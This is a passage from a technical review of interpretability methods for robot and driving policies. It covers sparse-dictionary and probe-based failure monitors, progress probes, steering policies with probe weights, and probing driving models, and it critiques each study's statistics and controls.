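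*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents MIND, a method that shares one sparse dictionary across all positions. MIND names a dictionary entry after a concept, such as "bowl grasped", only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the entry is active. It then checks the names on new episodes. The monitor counts an entry as active if it is active at any position, which is a form of max pooling. It also tracks how often each entry was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames and how often it switched on or off.

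A logistic classifier combines these numbers into a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold for three frames in a row. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the successful training episodes would give a false alarm. Because this rate is per episode, the threshold already allows for the many positions and frames in each episode.

On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used the full activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Their AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988 are too close to rank the two, so the dictionary's main advantage is that its entries have names. But the names didn't explain failures reliably. On OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter transformer, MIND identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

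The test contained 77 failures and 88 successes, a much higher failure rate than many robots would have in use. If one attempt in 100 failed and the detection rates stayed the same, three quarters of the alarms would be false. MIND also did much worse on a physical robot, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks and uncertainty ranges that included chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

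Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a monitor without any failures. They averaged the activations of π0.5's backbone over all tokens and fitted a linear regression to the fraction of the task remaining. At step t of a successful demonstration that lasts T steps, this fraction is 1 − t/T. If ẑ is the probe's prediction and μ is the average length of a successful demonstration, the alarm score is

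s = ẑ − (1 − t/μ)

With μ = 100, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe predicts that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.909 for whole episodes, compared with 0.930 for a small nonlinear classifier that also trained on failures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor detected 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. Training on robot actions seems to make progress easier to decode. Probes on π0.5 explained 83% of the variance in progress, compared with 69% for probes on the vision-language model it is based on.

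The AUROC is hard to interpret because the alarm score includes the elapsed time. Even if the probe always predicted the same value, the score would rise with t, and the monitor would rank episodes by length. If failed attempts last longer than successful ones, time alone would explain some of the result. MIND tests for this by comparing its monitor with a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. On π0.5, the rule responded a median of 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 for MIND's monitor. Comparing the progress probe with the same kind of rule would show how much it adds beyond elapsed time.

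The results on a physical robot are also unclear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for classifying individual moments, but the six task scores in their table average 0.72. The score for pouring coffee beans is 0.26 when the training data include that task and 0.84 when they don't, so the 0.26 may be an error.

### Steering robots with a probe's weights

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, used probes to improve robot policies while they ran. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained linear classifiers to detect failure. They then added a classifier's weights w to the activations r at the same position:

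r′ = r + sα (|r| / |w|) w

Here α sets the strength of the edit relative to the activations, and s is either +1 or −1. Over 15 simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random direction gave 44.0%. On eight tasks with Cosmos Policy, a diffusion transformer that generates video and actions together, the success rate rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

Lei and colleagues had to find by trial whether to add or subtract the classifier's weights. They chose to add them in six of the 15 tasks, even though the weights point towards failure. In one of these tasks, where the robot had to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, pushing the activations towards predicted failure raised the success rate from 39.3% to 90.0%. Lei and colleagues suggest that the direction represents some factor that can be either too weak or too strong. The random-direction control supports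 the choice of direction, but the classifier's accuracy can't be used to determine whether to add or subtract it.

The directions were also quite specific. In the soup task, the robot often picked up butter by mistake. When Lei and colleagues used the same vector in another version of the task, where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing, it lowered the success rate from about 59% without steering to 46%. The classifier had apparently learned a direction for one kind of mistake, not for failure in general.

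MIND reports a similar problem with the sign. On OpenVLA, fixing a single dictionary entry at a high value moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements. On π0.5, however, fixing the entry named for movement along +x reduced such movement from 36% to 6% of steps. Supervised probes had the same fault. Their predictive directions were about 95 to 105 degrees from the direction that most increased the action, so most of each one had no immediate effect on the action and the rest decreased it. These probes could still work in a monitor, which only needs to predict the movement.

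### Predicting other vehicles

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that imitates recorded drivers, a feed-forward network trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that predicts the movements of many vehicles. The probe predicts which cell of an 8×8 grid, 100 metres wide, a vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. None of the models stores the road as a convolutional map. In the first two, each vehicle has its own vector of 128 numbers, and the grid appears only in the probe's labels. An alarm that sounds when any vehicle is judged dangerous would still need its threshold corrected for the number of vehicles. With 127 other vehicles and an independent 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72%.

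Probes on the reinforcement-learning policy had higher F1 scores than those on the imitator, but so did probes on its raw input. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the traffic this policy generates is easier to predict. They therefore compared the policies by how much each probe improved on its own raw-input baseline, and the reinforcement-learning policy still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

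The imitator's probe put clearly more weight on the area near the car only in the last second before a collision. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern in far fewer collisions. Jeon and colleagues conclude that both policies detect the danger too late. But a policy that detects danger early will usually avoid the collision, so the analysis leaves out those cases. Including near misses would show whether early predictions help the policies avoid crashes.

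They also edited the predictions, using a method inspired by how Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent. They added the probe's weights for a chosen cell to another vehicle's vector in an early layer, then decoded the car's own plan from a later layer. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitator, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. This shows that information about other vehicles reaches the part of the network where the plan is decodable, but not that the car would drive differently, because the researchers judged the edits by the decoded plan. To test that, they could let the edited policies drive and count collisions, using random vectors of the same length as a control.
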